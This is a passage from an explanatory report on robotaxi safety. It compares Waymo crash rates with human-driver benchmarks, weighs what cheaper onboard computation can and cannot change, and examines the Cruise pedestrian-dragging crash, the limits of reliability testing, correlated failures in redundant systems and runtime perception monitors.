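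The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, reports in its own analysis, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, counting crashes of the kind that people would typically report to the police. The study covered nearly 50 million miles up to December 2024, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*. Auto Service World gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. It gives the rates of injury crashes as 0.28 and 1.49, a reduction of 81%.

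To make the comparison fair, the IIHS researchers had to decide which robotaxi crashes a human driver would have reported. Companies must report even minor scrapes, and the researchers judged that only about 22% of the reported incidents were serious enough to count. If they had counted 30% and Waymo's total had risen in proportion, the reduction would have been about 57% instead of 68%.

The choice of outcome and benchmark has an even larger effect on the results for individual cities. Streetsblog (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate in the IIHS study was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the difference. AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* notes that Austin was an exception to the overall result. Waymo's own figures for injury crashes instead show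 a larger reduction in San Francisco (90%) than in Phoenix (71%). The IIHS study counted only 64 driverless Waymo crashes across all four cities, so its result for any one city could depend on a few crashes.

### Choosing the human benchmark

Waymo adjusts its human benchmark for where its cars drive, because crashes are more common in dense parts of a city. For both its own cars and human-driven ones, it counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. Nationally, there are about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but these involve 3.3 vehicles, because many crashes involve two or more. Comparing Waymo's per-vehicle rate with the national per-crash rate would make its cars look much worse than they are.

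Human drivers don't report many of their crashes to police, so Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate accordingly. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles and the reduction would be 74%. The share of unreported crashes may vary between cities. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse on those measures.

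The choice of human driver explains only part of the difference between Waymo's rate of injury crashes and the human rate. Some critics argue that the average driver is too low a standard because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Even if excluding those drivers halved the human rate, Waymo's would still be about 64% lower.

Newer cars are a stricter benchmark because many have automatic emergency braking. A comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, done with the insurer Swiss Re, found that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars. Property damage claims were 88% and 86% lower, respectively, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

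Robotaxis also drive empty between trips, so they sometimes have fewer people inside to injure. This cannot explain the whole reduction, because Waymo counts injuries to anyone involved in the crash, and airbag deployments fell by about as much as injury crashes.

Other limits are harder to adjust for. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped. Waymo's comparison excludes motorways, and none of the cities in its data gets much snow. It does not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. It also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, even if the car contributed to them, for example by stopping suddenly before two vehicles behind it collided with each other.

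IIHS's president, David Harkey, says the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". IIHS also warns that the current system for collecting crash data cannot keep up with a large expansion of robotaxis.

### How much of the difference is due to computation

Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes is close to the 80% assumed for the safer car in the earlier cost example, but it does not show how much a better computer contributed. Waymo's cars differ from human-driven cars in many ways. They have lidar and radar, use detailed maps, obey speed limits, never drive drunk, and can ask a remote human for information in confusing situations. A smaller computer might have been enough for much of the same reduction.

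The types of crash suggest where more computation could still help. Human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections over the same distance, while Waymo's cars had 15. The difference was much smaller for rear-end injury crashes. Human drivers would have had 169 and Waymo's cars had 88, almost half of Waymo's total. Since the IIHS study found that Waymo's cars hit other vehicles from behind 91% less often than human drivers do, most of those 88 crashes probably involved another vehicle hitting the Waymo from behind. A faster computer can do little to prevent such crashes, except perhaps by helping the car avoid sudden braking.

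*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of their rates. The comparison requires no mileage data, so the study can include every company that reports driverless crashes. Its results agree with Waymo's finding that intersection and single-vehicle crashes fell more than average. But a change in the mix cannot show whether the total number of crashes fell, or whether computation caused the change.

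Comparing two fleets that differ only in their computers would isolate the effect of computation. At Waymo's current rate of injury crashes, each fleet would have to drive about 2.2 billion miles for the same 80% chance of detecting a 10% improvement as in the earlier example. That is eight times the distance Waymo's cars have driven so far. If the better computer halved the injury crash rate, 70 million miles per fleet would be enough.

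Replaying the fleet's crashes in simulation is cheaper than road testing but would be misleading on its own. It could show which crashes a better computer would have avoided, but not which ones the current computer already avoids. To find those, the developer would also have to replay near misses and ordinary driving with a slower computer or a smaller network and count the new crashes.

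## What cheaper computation changes and what it does not

When computation gets cheaper, developers can afford to prevent some crashes that used to cost too much to prevent. The gain is usually smaller than you would expect from the fall in chip prices, because a vehicle's computer also needs memory, electricity and cooling, and most cars keep the computer they were sold with.

### What a dollar and a watt buy

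Manufacturers rate chips by peak speed, the number of simple operations a chip could do each second if every part of it were always busy. They usually give it in TOPS, or trillions of operations a second. Nvidia rates its Drive AGX Thor vehicle computer at 1,000 TOPS, about four times the 254 of its predecessor, Orin. Waymo says its custom chips together deliver more than 1,000 TOPS for processing sensor data and running neural networks, and its cars also carry processors from other companies. Waymo also says its onboard computing power has grown twentyfold in eight years, or doubled about every 22 months.

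Carmakers negotiate the price of vehicle computers privately, but Nvidia sells a similar computer for robots, the Jetson Thor, at a public price. The table compares it with the B200, a data-centre chip from the same design generation. The figures are Nvidia's from launch, and the B200 price is the midpoint of the range Nvidia's chief executive gave.

| | Jetson Thor (robots) | B200 (data centres) |
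|---|---|---|
| Peak speed | 2,070 TOPS | 18,000 TOPS |
| Power | up to 130 W | 1,000 W |
| Price | $3,499 | about $35,000 |
| TOPS per watt | 16 | 18 |
| TOPS per dollar | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Memory bandwidth | 273 GB/s | 8,000 GB/s |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 0.08 GB/s | 0.23 GB/s |

The two are almost equal in peak operations per watt and per dollar, although the B200 needs a server around it. The B200 has about three times as much memory bandwidth per dollar. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data from its memory, often determines how fast a neural network runs.

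Peak figures from different makers are hard to compare. Both speeds in the table are for 4-bit numbers and assume that the chip can skip half the multiplications because one of the numbers is zero. Without that assumption, the Jetson Thor's peak is 1,035 TOPS with 4-bit numbers and about 517 with 8-bit numbers.

### Why peak speed is misleading

A language model that writes its answer one token at a time has to read nearly all its parameters from memory for each token. The time per token is therefore at least

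the larger of (model size ÷ memory bandwidth) and (operations ÷ peak speed).

Tesla's HW3 computer, which the company began installing in 2019, has chips with a peak of 72 TOPS and a stated memory bandwidth of 68 GB/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap*. If such a chip ran a model with a billion one-byte parameters, reading them would take about 15 milliseconds, while the two billion operations would take 0.03 milliseconds at peak speed. The arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time, and doubling their number would not make the model noticeably faster.

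A data centre can reduce this waste by reading the parameters once and using them for many customers' requests, but a car has only its own scene to process. Waymo says its computers often work on such small batches, so it tries to maximize the speed they achieve in practice rather than their peak speed.

The same problem affects claims about new chips. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said that the company's AI5 chip will be 40 times better than its current vehicle chip, AI4, "by some metrics". Tom's Hardware estimates AI5's memory bandwidth at 768 to 1,536 GB/s, based on the memory packages visible on a sample. AI4's is 224 GB/s, so if the estimate is right, a model limited by memory bandwidth would run only about 3.4 to 6.9 times as fast on AI5.

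Networks that detect objects in images use each parameter many times per image, so memory bandwidth limits them less. Peak speed is still a poor guide to how fast they run, so a developer choosing a chip has to time the actual software on it. The data-centre chip that Schafhalter and colleagues tested has 3.75 times the peak speed of the automotive one, but it ran the six detection networks between 2.95 and 8.46 times as fast.

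### Prices do not fall evenly

The price of running AI models in data centres has fallen quickly. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate that the price of a given level of performance on language-model benchmarks has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. After removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, they attribute the remaining improvement, about threefold a year, to more efficient algorithms.

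Developers who use such models for simulation or to label training images benefit directly, but the saving per task can be smaller than the fall in price. If a token costs a tenth as much but a newer model writes five times as many tokens to finish a task, the task costs half as much. Better algorithms also help on the car's own computer, but only if the improved model fits in memory and runs on time.

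Some vehicle hardware has become more expensive. A worldwide shortage of memory chips has doubled the cost of making Tesla's AI4 computer, according to *Tesla AI3, Musk*, TecnoAndroid's report on Musk's remarks to shareholders in December 2026. Tesla also cut the memory of a planned successor, AI4.5, from 32 to 24 gigabytes. It then scrapped the chip after problems with memory bandwidth, according to two unnamed people cited in The Information's *Tesla Cancels AI Chip for Vehicles*. Tesla has not confirmed this.

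Suppose that in the earlier example's $10,000 computer, the processors cost $4,000, the memory costs $1,500, and the housing, cooling and installation cost the rest. If the price of processors falls by 90%, the computer still costs $6,400. If the price of memory also doubles, the computer costs $7,900, which is 21% less than before.

### How a lower price changes the best amount

The net-benefit rule tells a developer to add computation until the last cent spent saves one cent of harm. When computation becomes cheaper, a cent buys more of it, so the developer should use more. How much more depends on how quickly harm falls. Suppose that

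harm per mile = A × x^(−b),

where x is the amount of computation, A is the harm when x is 1, and b sets how quickly the harm falls. If b is 0.2, ten times the computation leaves 10^(−0.2), or 63%, of the harm, so it removes about 37%. Removing 90% would take 100,000 times the computation.

If each unit of computation costs p, the developer minimizes A × x^(−b) + px. The best amount is

x = (bA/p)^(1/(1 + b)).

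With b = 0.2, a tenfold fall in the price of computation raises the best amount to use by a factor of 6.8. The table shows the effect for a car that already uses the best amount and starts with 8.4 cents of harm per mile, as in the earlier example of a car 80% safer than human drivers.

| Price of computation | Best amount | Harm per mile | Spending per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting price | 1 | 8.4 cents | 1.7 cents |
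| 10 times lower | 6.8 | 5.7 cents | 1.1 cents |
| 100 times lower | 46 | 3.9 cents | 0.8 cents |
| 1,000 times lower | 316 | 2.7 cents | 0.5 cents |

A tenfold fall in the price of computation reduces both harm and the developer's spending on computation by 32%. If the developer kept spending 1.7 cents, harm would fall by 37%, to 5.3 cents, but the extra 0.5 cents of spending would prevent only 0.4 cents of harm.

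The exponent b = 0.2 is only illustrative. Ten times the computation would remove 68% of the harm if b were 0.5, but only 21% if b were 0.1. We can't estimate b from Waymo's scaling study because the study did not measure collisions separately.

Some harm does not depend on the car's computer, such as injuries from crashes in which another driver rear-ends the car while it waits at a red light. If half of the 8.4 cents comes from such crashes, ten times the computation removes 37% of the other half, or about 18% of the total.

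### Power and heat

Cheaper chips can lead to higher electricity use. If a new chip does an operation for a tenth of the price and half the energy, a developer who uses it to do ten times the computation pays the same for hardware as before, but the computer draws five times as much power. In the earlier cost example, electricity would rise from 0.75 to 3.75 cents a mile, more than the 3.3 cents for the hardware.

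The car also has to remove the computer's heat. *The Architectural Implications of Autonomous Driving* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) estimates that a car's air conditioning uses about 77 watts to remove the heat from a 100-watt computer. At that rate, a 1-kilowatt computer would draw 1.77 kilowatts from the battery, including cooling. Without the computer, an electric car that uses 0.25 kilowatt-hours a mile for driving could travel 300 miles on a 75-kilowatt-hour battery. The computer would reduce that range to about 220 miles at an average of 20 miles an hour. At 60 miles an hour, the computer runs for a third as long per mile, so the range would fall by about 11%.

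Waymo reduces this burden by connecting its computers to the vehicle's liquid cooling system, so they can run at full speed in the Phoenix heat. Tesla designed its AI5 chip and a later one, AI6, mainly for data centres and its Optimus robots. The company is considering lower-power versions of both because the current designs could shorten a car's range, according to CNA's *Tesla scraps AI4.5 chip over memory bandwidth issues, The Information reports*.

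Designers also have to provide enough computing power for the busiest moments. Jishen Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, points out on the blog of SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, that much of this capacity therefore sits idle in ordinary traffic. An idle processor uses less electricity than a busy one, but the cooling system still has to handle the heat of peak use.

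Sudhakar, Sze and Karaman (2023), in *Data Centers on Wheels*, calculate that if a billion automated vehicles each drove for an hour a day with an 840-watt computer, powering those computers would cause about as much greenhouse gas emissions as the world's data centres did at the time. In one of their scenarios, almost all vehicles are automated by 2050 and their computing workload doubles every three years. The computers' energy efficiency would then have to double faster than every 1.1 years to keep their emissions below that level.

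### Sensors, brakes and repeated testing

More computation can get more information out of a sensor. Waymo's custom chips, for example, reduce noise in night-time images by combining several frames. But no amount of computation can reveal a child who is completely hidden behind a van, or shorten the braking distance, which was 64 of the 84 metres needed to stop in the earlier motorway example.

Each new chip or larger network also requires new tests, because it changes the car's timing and decisions. On an April 2026 call with investors, Musk said that the limit on expanding Tesla's robotaxi service was "really rigorous validation", according to Alvarez's *FULL TRANSCRIPT* (2026). Cheaper computation reduces the cost of simulated tests but does little for road tests, which need vehicles, staff and time.

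Repeated testing can make a small upgrade uneconomic for a small fleet. If testing a new computer costs $50 million and 10,000 cars each drive 300,000 miles, the tests add 1.7 cents a mile. An upgrade that prevents 1 cent of harm per mile would then cost more than it saves, even if the chip were free.

### When the computer is fixed for the vehicle's life

Cheaper computation does not improve a car already sold if its computer is too expensive to replace. According to Electrek (2026), Tesla sold millions of cars with the HW3 computer, told buyers that the cars had all the hardware needed for full self-driving, and charged up to $15,000 for the software.

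On the April call, Musk said that HW3 "simply does not have the capability" to drive without human supervision. The main reason he gave was its memory bandwidth, an eighth of AI4's. He called memory bandwidth "the choke point" for models that generate output step by step.

At Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December, Musk gave a new explanation for the figure. He said the gap was supposed to be threefold and blamed a hardware bug in a component that another company had designed for the chip's network controller. The published figures, 68 GB/s for HW3 and 224 GB/s for AI4, do differ by a factor of about three. According to an Electrek estimate summarized in UA.News' *Маск признал дефект чипа HW3 примерно в 4 млн Tesla*, HW3 reaches about 28 GB/s if it really has an eighth of AI4's bandwidth, which is roughly 40% of what Tesla claimed in 2019.

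The 28 GB/s figure is calculated from Musk's ratio, not measured, and it assumes that AI4 achieves its full published bandwidth. Musk did not name the other company or say when Tesla found the bug. If he is right, the one-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would need 36 milliseconds per token on HW3 instead of 15, and a developer who relied on the published specification would have chosen a model that was too slow.

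Tesla's options show why replacing a car's computer is hard. Musk said in April that the cameras would need replacing along with the computer, and that service centres would be too slow, so Tesla would have to set up small factories in major cities. By December Tesla had announced no such programme, according to *Tesla отказывается от апгрейда HW3 ради перехода на AI4*. Musk instead confirmed that owners could transfer their software to a new AI4 car bought at a discount, but did not give the terms. Tesla has also made a smaller, distilled version of its driving software for HW3. Distillation can pass on some later improvements, but not those that need a model too large for HW3.

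About 4 million cars have HW3. Replacing all their computers and cameras would cost about $8 billion, assuming $2,000 per car for parts and labour.

A manufacturer can reduce this risk by installing more computing power than the first software needs. Suppose a larger computer adds $500 to the price of a car, and there is a 30% chance that the smaller one will need replacing later for $3,000. The expected replacement cost is $900, so the larger computer is the better choice. If chip prices are falling quickly, it may make more sense to install a computer that mechanics can swap easily and upgrade it later. Robotaxi companies have less of this problem because they own their vehicles and wear them out faster, so they have more frequent chances to install new computers.

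### Borrowing a data centre

A car with an old computer could still use newer chips over the mobile network. In tests by Schafhalter and colleagues, one of the more accurate detection models took 859 milliseconds on the automotive chip and 147 on the data-centre chip. With a deadline of 500 milliseconds, the car could use that model only if sending the images to the data centre and returning the answer took no more than 353 milliseconds in total.

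If the car uploads a 1-megabyte image at 50 megabits a second, the upload takes 160 milliseconds. Network delays add another 50 milliseconds, and the answer still arrives in time. At 10 megabits a second, the upload alone takes 800 milliseconds, so the car has to use its own, less accurate result. A car in a tunnel or a crowded area may have to rely on its own results for minutes at a time.

Schafhalter and colleagues propose other uses of the cloud that are less sensitive to delay. A data centre could prepare plans for unlikely events, such as a parked car pulling out, and send them to the car before they are needed. Cars could also share their positions through the data centre, so that each would know about other connected vehicles in its blind spots, but not about pedestrians or older cars without a connection.

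A connected car's own computer has to be good enough to keep it safe at its current speed if the connection fails. If a manufacturer installs a less powerful computer because the cloud usually helps, or lets the car drive faster when it is connected, losing the connection becomes a hazard. A network outage could then affect many cars at once. According to Zhao, how best to divide the work between the car and remote computers is an open question.

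### Whether manufacturers spend the gain on safety

A faster computer reduces risk only if the manufacturer does not use the improvement for something else, such as driving faster. In the earlier motorway example, responding 100 milliseconds sooner shortens the stopping distance from 82 metres to 79. If the manufacturer then raises the speed from 30 to 30.6 m/s, passengers arrive 2% sooner, but the stopping distance is 82 metres again. When both cars brake equally hard, impact speed depends only on how much the stopping distance exceeds the distance to the obstacle, so the faster car hits any obstacle at the same speed as the old one did.

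Safety standards can encourage this. In the earlier robot arm example, the factory used a shorter reaction time to raise the arm's speed from 1 to almost 1.3 m/s at the same distance from people. The factory still meets the standard, but if a sensor fails, the arm could hit someone with about 1.7 times as much kinetic energy.

A manufacturer can also use extra computation to replace sensors. Waymo's fifth-generation cars had 29 cameras, according to Schafhalter and colleagues, while Waymo says its latest system has 13. Its computing power increased, but its cameras also improved. The reduction is therefore not evidence that Waymo gave up safety to save money. Fewer cameras can also leave more computing power for each image.

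Using the gain to drive in more places is harder to judge. Suppose a robotaxi service causes 4 cents of harm a mile on city streets and expands to roads where it causes 8 cents, while human drivers cause 30 cents on either. If the service drives equally far on both, its average harm rises from 4 to 6 cents a mile. Yet each mile it drives on the new roads in place of a human driver prevents 22 cents of harm. The service should be compared with human drivers on the same roads, not with its own earlier average. An expansion that mainly creates new trips or replaces train trips could still increase total harm.

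Manufacturers may also stop adding computing power once they consider it sufficient. In November 2026, Musk said that Tesla's cars would stay on AI4 because it was "enough to solve superhuman driving", and that AI5 would go to the Optimus robot, according to Teslarati's *Tesla eyes AI5 chip as exclusive Optimus trait, not needed for self-driving* (2026). Under the net-benefit rule, a car that is already safer than a human driver should still be upgraded if the upgrade would prevent more harm than it costs. Stopping could still be the right decision, since memory prices are high and AI4's cost has already doubled, but Tesla has not published the figures needed to tell.

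There is little public evidence on how manufacturers divide the gain between safety and performance. Waymo reports that its latency has fallen and its computing power has risen, but it does not say how much faster or closer to other road users its cars drive as a result. An outside researcher could compare speeds, following distances and crash rates on the same streets before and after a change of computer. If the cars responded sooner but also drove faster and followed more closely, the manufacturer would have used at least part of the gain for performance.

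## When the assumptions behind a risk bound are wrong

A calculated limit on crash risk depends on assumptions. A reachability check assumes that the sensors detect every road user, and a set of rollouts assumes that simulated pedestrians behave like real ones. For any such limit,

P(crash) ≤ P(crash if the assumptions hold) + P(the assumptions fail).

This is true because every crash happens either while the assumptions hold or while at least one of them is false.

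Suppose that in each hour of driving, a planner has a 10⁻⁶ chance of causing a crash if its assumptions hold, and the assumptions have a 10⁻⁵ chance of failing. The bound on crash risk is the sum of the two, 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. If the developer adds enough computation to cut the planner's risk a thousandfold, to 10⁻⁹, the bound falls by only about 9%. Halving the chance that the assumptions fail would instead lower it by about 45%.

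The inequality is pessimistic because it counts every failed assumption as a crash. If only one failure in 100 led to a crash, the thousandfold improvement in the planner would lower the limit by 91%. But the developer would need evidence for that rate, which is hard to get because assumptions often fail in situations that nobody has studied.

### Undetected people and unexpected movements

If the car has not detected a pedestrian, its software calculates no reachable set for them, so a path straight through them passes the safety check. The detector may give no warning either. Detectors attach a confidence score to each object they report, but *TRIM* (2026), a paper on monitoring lidar detectors, points out that a missed object may have no score.

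Such misses can be common. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) ran YOLOv8, a widely used detector, on 2,693 everyday photographs containing 10,777 people, and it missed 35.7% of the people. A car should do much better because it combines several sensors and many frames.

A car can also detect someone but misjudge what they could do. If it mistakes a cyclist riding at 8 m/s for a pedestrian and assumes a top speed of 3 m/s, the cyclist will be 10 metres outside the reachable set after two seconds. Even a correctly identified pedestrian can exceed the assumed speed if another vehicle hits them and throws them into the car's path.

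### Conformal prediction in changed conditions

In the earlier example of conformal prediction, a circle with a radius of 0.8 metres around each predicted position missed at most 5% of pedestrians. If the developer collected the data on dry days and rain makes the predictions worse, the 5% limit no longer applies.

Suppose that the prediction errors follow a two-dimensional bell curve and that rain multiplies them all by k. A circle that missed a share α of pedestrians in dry weather then misses

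α^(1/k²).

| Increase in prediction errors | Misses with a 5% circle | Misses with a 0.1% circle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.1% |
| 25% | 15% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 26% | 4.6% |
| 100% | 47% | 18% |

When errors grow by half, the miss rate rises proportionally more under a stricter limit, and more data from dry days would not prevent this. A circle designed to miss 5% of pedestrians misses about five times as many as intended, while one designed to miss 0.1% misses 46 times as many.

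The car could instead adjust the circle as it drives, widening the radius by 19 centimetres each time the circle misses a pedestrian and shrinking it by 1 centimetre each time it doesn't. The radius settles where the circle misses 1 time in 20, whatever the weather. But the circle grows only after it has missed some pedestrians, and the 5% is an average over a long period, so this method does not protect the first pedestrians the car meets in the rain.

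### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to the robotaxi company Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped beneath it. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise (2024) published a partly redacted report on the crash by Exponent, an engineering firm it had hired. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so the car apparently worked as designed in a situation that its design did not cover.

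The Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan had started side by side at a green light. The pedestrian crossed ahead of them against her signal, passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. Koopman (2024) combined the published timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. The main events are below, with times relative to the moment the Cruise car first touched her.

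| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 s | The car's predictions for the Nissan and the pedestrian are consistent with a collision between them |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h without braking |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, when the car is about 6.5 metres from where it will hit her |
| −0.25 s | The Cruise car's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 s | The Cruise car hits her at 30 km/h |
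| 1.78 s | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 5.8 s | It detects a mismatch in its wheel rotations and begins to stop |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good, having dragged her about 6 metres |

Better computation could have made the impact less severe. Exponent calculates that a brake command 0.78 seconds before contact would have avoided it, but she landed at that moment, and the car didn't respond until half a second later. Assuming hard braking at 7 m/s², a command a tenth of a second after she landed would have reduced the impact speed from 30 to about 12 km/h. A faster chip alone might not have been enough, because the software had been losing track of her since shortly after the Nissan hit her. The car finally braked for an unidentified object in its lane.

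The car could also have slowed down much earlier. Its software compared the predicted paths of other road users with its own planned path, but did not check whether those road users would collide with each other. For 20 road users, comparing every pair takes only 190 checks. When the predictions first indicated a collision, the car was travelling at about 24 km/h. Gentle braking at 2 m/s² would have stopped it within about 11 metres, more than 20 metres short of where it hit her.

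Exponent nevertheless concludes that the car might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own braking calculation, since the Nissan hit her two seconds before the car's last chance to brake. Koopman argues that the car had time to avoid her. He also reports that Cruise staff called tracking a pedestrian through such an impact "unrealistic", which suggests that they left it out on purpose.

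The car dragged the pedestrian for a different reason. The collision software used the pedestrian's last tracked position, which was wrong, and misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car therefore pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in the outermost lane, but a map error prevented the software from treating that lane as a place to stop. Cruise had designed the manoeuvre to get a car out of traffic after a minor collision, without accounting for the possibility that someone was underneath.

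Knowing where the woman was might have prevented the dragging, and a larger network might have located her, because her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout. Recognising her as a pedestrian would not have prevented it, because the software responded to everything except vehicles as if it were a person.

*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests that after a crash with a pedestrian, a car should wait for a remote human to confirm that it may move. This simple rule would have needed almost no computation. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already dragging the pedestrian.

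### Why testing cannot prove very low failure rates

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) showed why developers cannot rely on testing to find such gaps when failures must be very rare. It considers software whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most 10⁻⁹, the kind of standard engineers set for flight controls. Software at that limit would fail about once in 10 billion hours, so a single copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

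Fixing bugs as they appear makes software more reliable, but too slowly to meet the standard. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, one program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to meet the standard. Finding the last bug would take about 340,000 years, because each successive bug causes failures less often than the one before.

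Past success is also weak evidence about a longer future. If a system has run for t hours without failing, and every failure rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, its chance of running for another s hours without failing is

t ÷ (t + s).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is only 50%. To be 99.9% sure of the next 1,000 hours, the developer would need 999,000 failure-free hours. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood therefore calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

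Cars have a less demanding safety target than flight controls. At 30 miles an hour, the US death rate of 1.1 per 100 million miles is about one death in 3 million hours. If 10,000 robotaxis each drove for 20 hours a day, they would drive 73 million hours in a year, enough to compare their death rate with that of human drivers, as long as the software did not change. But the developer could not have this evidence before release, and other road users would bear the risk while the fleet collected it.

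A single assumption is easier to test. By the rule of three, showing that it fails less than once in 100,000 hours takes 300,000 hours without a failure. Developers can run some of those hours in simulation if the simulator accurately models what the assumption describes. However, they can only test an assumption this way if somebody has written it down.

### Multiplying the failure rates of redundant systems

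If two perception systems fail independently and each misses one pedestrian in 1,000, both miss the same pedestrian only once in a million. Under that assumption, redundancy seems to avoid the need for long tests, because the developer only has to verify the one-in-1,000 rate for each system.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently by running 27 versions of the same program on a million inputs. According to Butler and Finelli, the versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, but several versions failed on the same input much more often than independence would predict. Knight and Leveson rejected independence with 99% confidence. Later experiments supported their conclusion, although researchers have debated how credible all these experiments are.

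Failures can coincide even when the teams never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of scenes are difficult, perhaps because a pedestrian in dark clothes is crossing an unlit road. Two systems each miss the pedestrian in 10% of these scenes and never miss one elsewhere. Each system then fails in 0.1% of all scenes, so multiplying gives a combined rate of one in a million. The true rate is

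1% × 10% × 10% = 0.01%,

or one in 10,000, which is 100 times as high. The second system still reduces misses tenfold, but not a thousandfold.

A short test may not reveal that programs tend to fail together. Butler and Finelli give an example with three programs that vote, each of which fails once in 10,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together about three times in 100 million hours. If they actually fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing will probably show no shared failure, and a developer who assumes independence will underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 300.

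Using different sensors reduces overlapping failures more than using different programmers does. A radar can detect a pedestrian in the dark when a camera might not. But if both sensors feed the same prediction software, one mistake in that software makes both ineffective.

Multiplication is easier to defend when the backup is simple enough that it might contain no faults at all. Suppose that a complex controller fails once in 10,000 hours, and engineers judge that there is a 1% chance of any fault in a simple braking controller. The chance that both fail in a given hour is then at most

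10⁻⁴ × 1% = 10⁻⁶.

If the simple program contains a fault, the fault is there every hour, so it cannot be more likely to be there in the hours when the complex program fails. But the 1% is still a judgement, and it covers only programming faults. If engineers assumed a dry road when designing both controllers, ice could make both fail.

### Monitoring the assumptions while driving

A car can also check its assumptions as it drives, and slow down or stop when one seems to be false. Zimmermann and colleagues built a monitor that predicts when the object detector YOLOv8 has missed someone. It reduces the internal signals of YOLOv8 and of DINO, a general-purpose image network, to a vector of 64 numbers each, then measures the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A large angle means that YOLOv8 has probably missed someone.

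The researchers trained the monitor on about 58,000 photographs, each labeled with whether YOLOv8 had found everyone in it. They set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of the images in which YOLOv8 had missed nobody. The table shows the share of people that YOLOv8 missed.

| Images | Without the monitor | In images the monitor accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 35.7% | 15.5% |
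| Rain, snow or fog | 33.9% | 28.6% |

In everyday photographs, the monitor more than halved the share of people missed in the images it accepted. With the same threshold, it helped much less in bad weather. Across six kinds of unusual image, including bad weather, cartoons and tattoos, YOLOv8 missed an average of 65.8% of people in the accepted images. The paper's own results contradict its conclusion, which claims about 85% detection for both familiar and unfamiliar images.

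A flagged image also does not show where the undetected person is, so the car can only drive more cautiously. Running two networks on every image takes extra time, which the study did not measure. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest running the monitor only every few frames, but a pedestrian could appear between checks.

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports better results for FAME, a monitor that checks perception against a written specification. In 100 difficult scenarios, perception failed 31 times without any internal warning. The monitor caught 29 of these and missed two, or 6.5%. With so few failures, the true miss rate could be as high as 21%. The study attributes at least one miss to a gap in the specification, so the monitor's list of assumptions was also incomplete.

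The monitor gave no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios, but the study's 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate is 3.6%, or about one scenario in 28. That rate would be far too high if each alarm made the car brake suddenly.

If a monitor misses a share m of assumption failures, and the car always reaches safety after a warning, the inequality becomes

P(crash) ≤ P(crash if the assumptions hold) + m × P(the assumptions fail),

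leaving aside any crashes that false alarms cause. With m = 6.5%, the assumption failures in the first example contribute 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ instead of 10⁻⁵. Cutting the planner's own risk from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ would then lower the limit by about 61%, not 9%. A good monitor therefore makes computation spent on planning more valuable.

A monitor that needs little computation can predict failures better than an elaborate one. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) compared monitors that predict when a lane-mapping network will make large errors. Each monitor's score was the chance that it ranked a random failure as riskier than a random success, so guessing would score 0.5. A monitor that used the network's internal signals scored 0.780, while one that used only the network's outputs scored 0.825. A developer should test the simpler monitor first, and spend computation on the elaborate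 one only if it catches failures that the simpler one misses.

### Limiting where the car drives and learning from the road

A developer can also keep the car out of conditions in which its assumptions are likely to fail. If heavy rain accounts for 2% of a robotaxi's driving but half of all assumption failures, a robotaxi that stays parked in heavy rain gives up 2% of its driving and avoids half of those failures. It still needs to detect heavy rain that starts during a trip. This approach would not have prevented the Cruise crash, which happened on an ordinary city street where the car had permission to drive.

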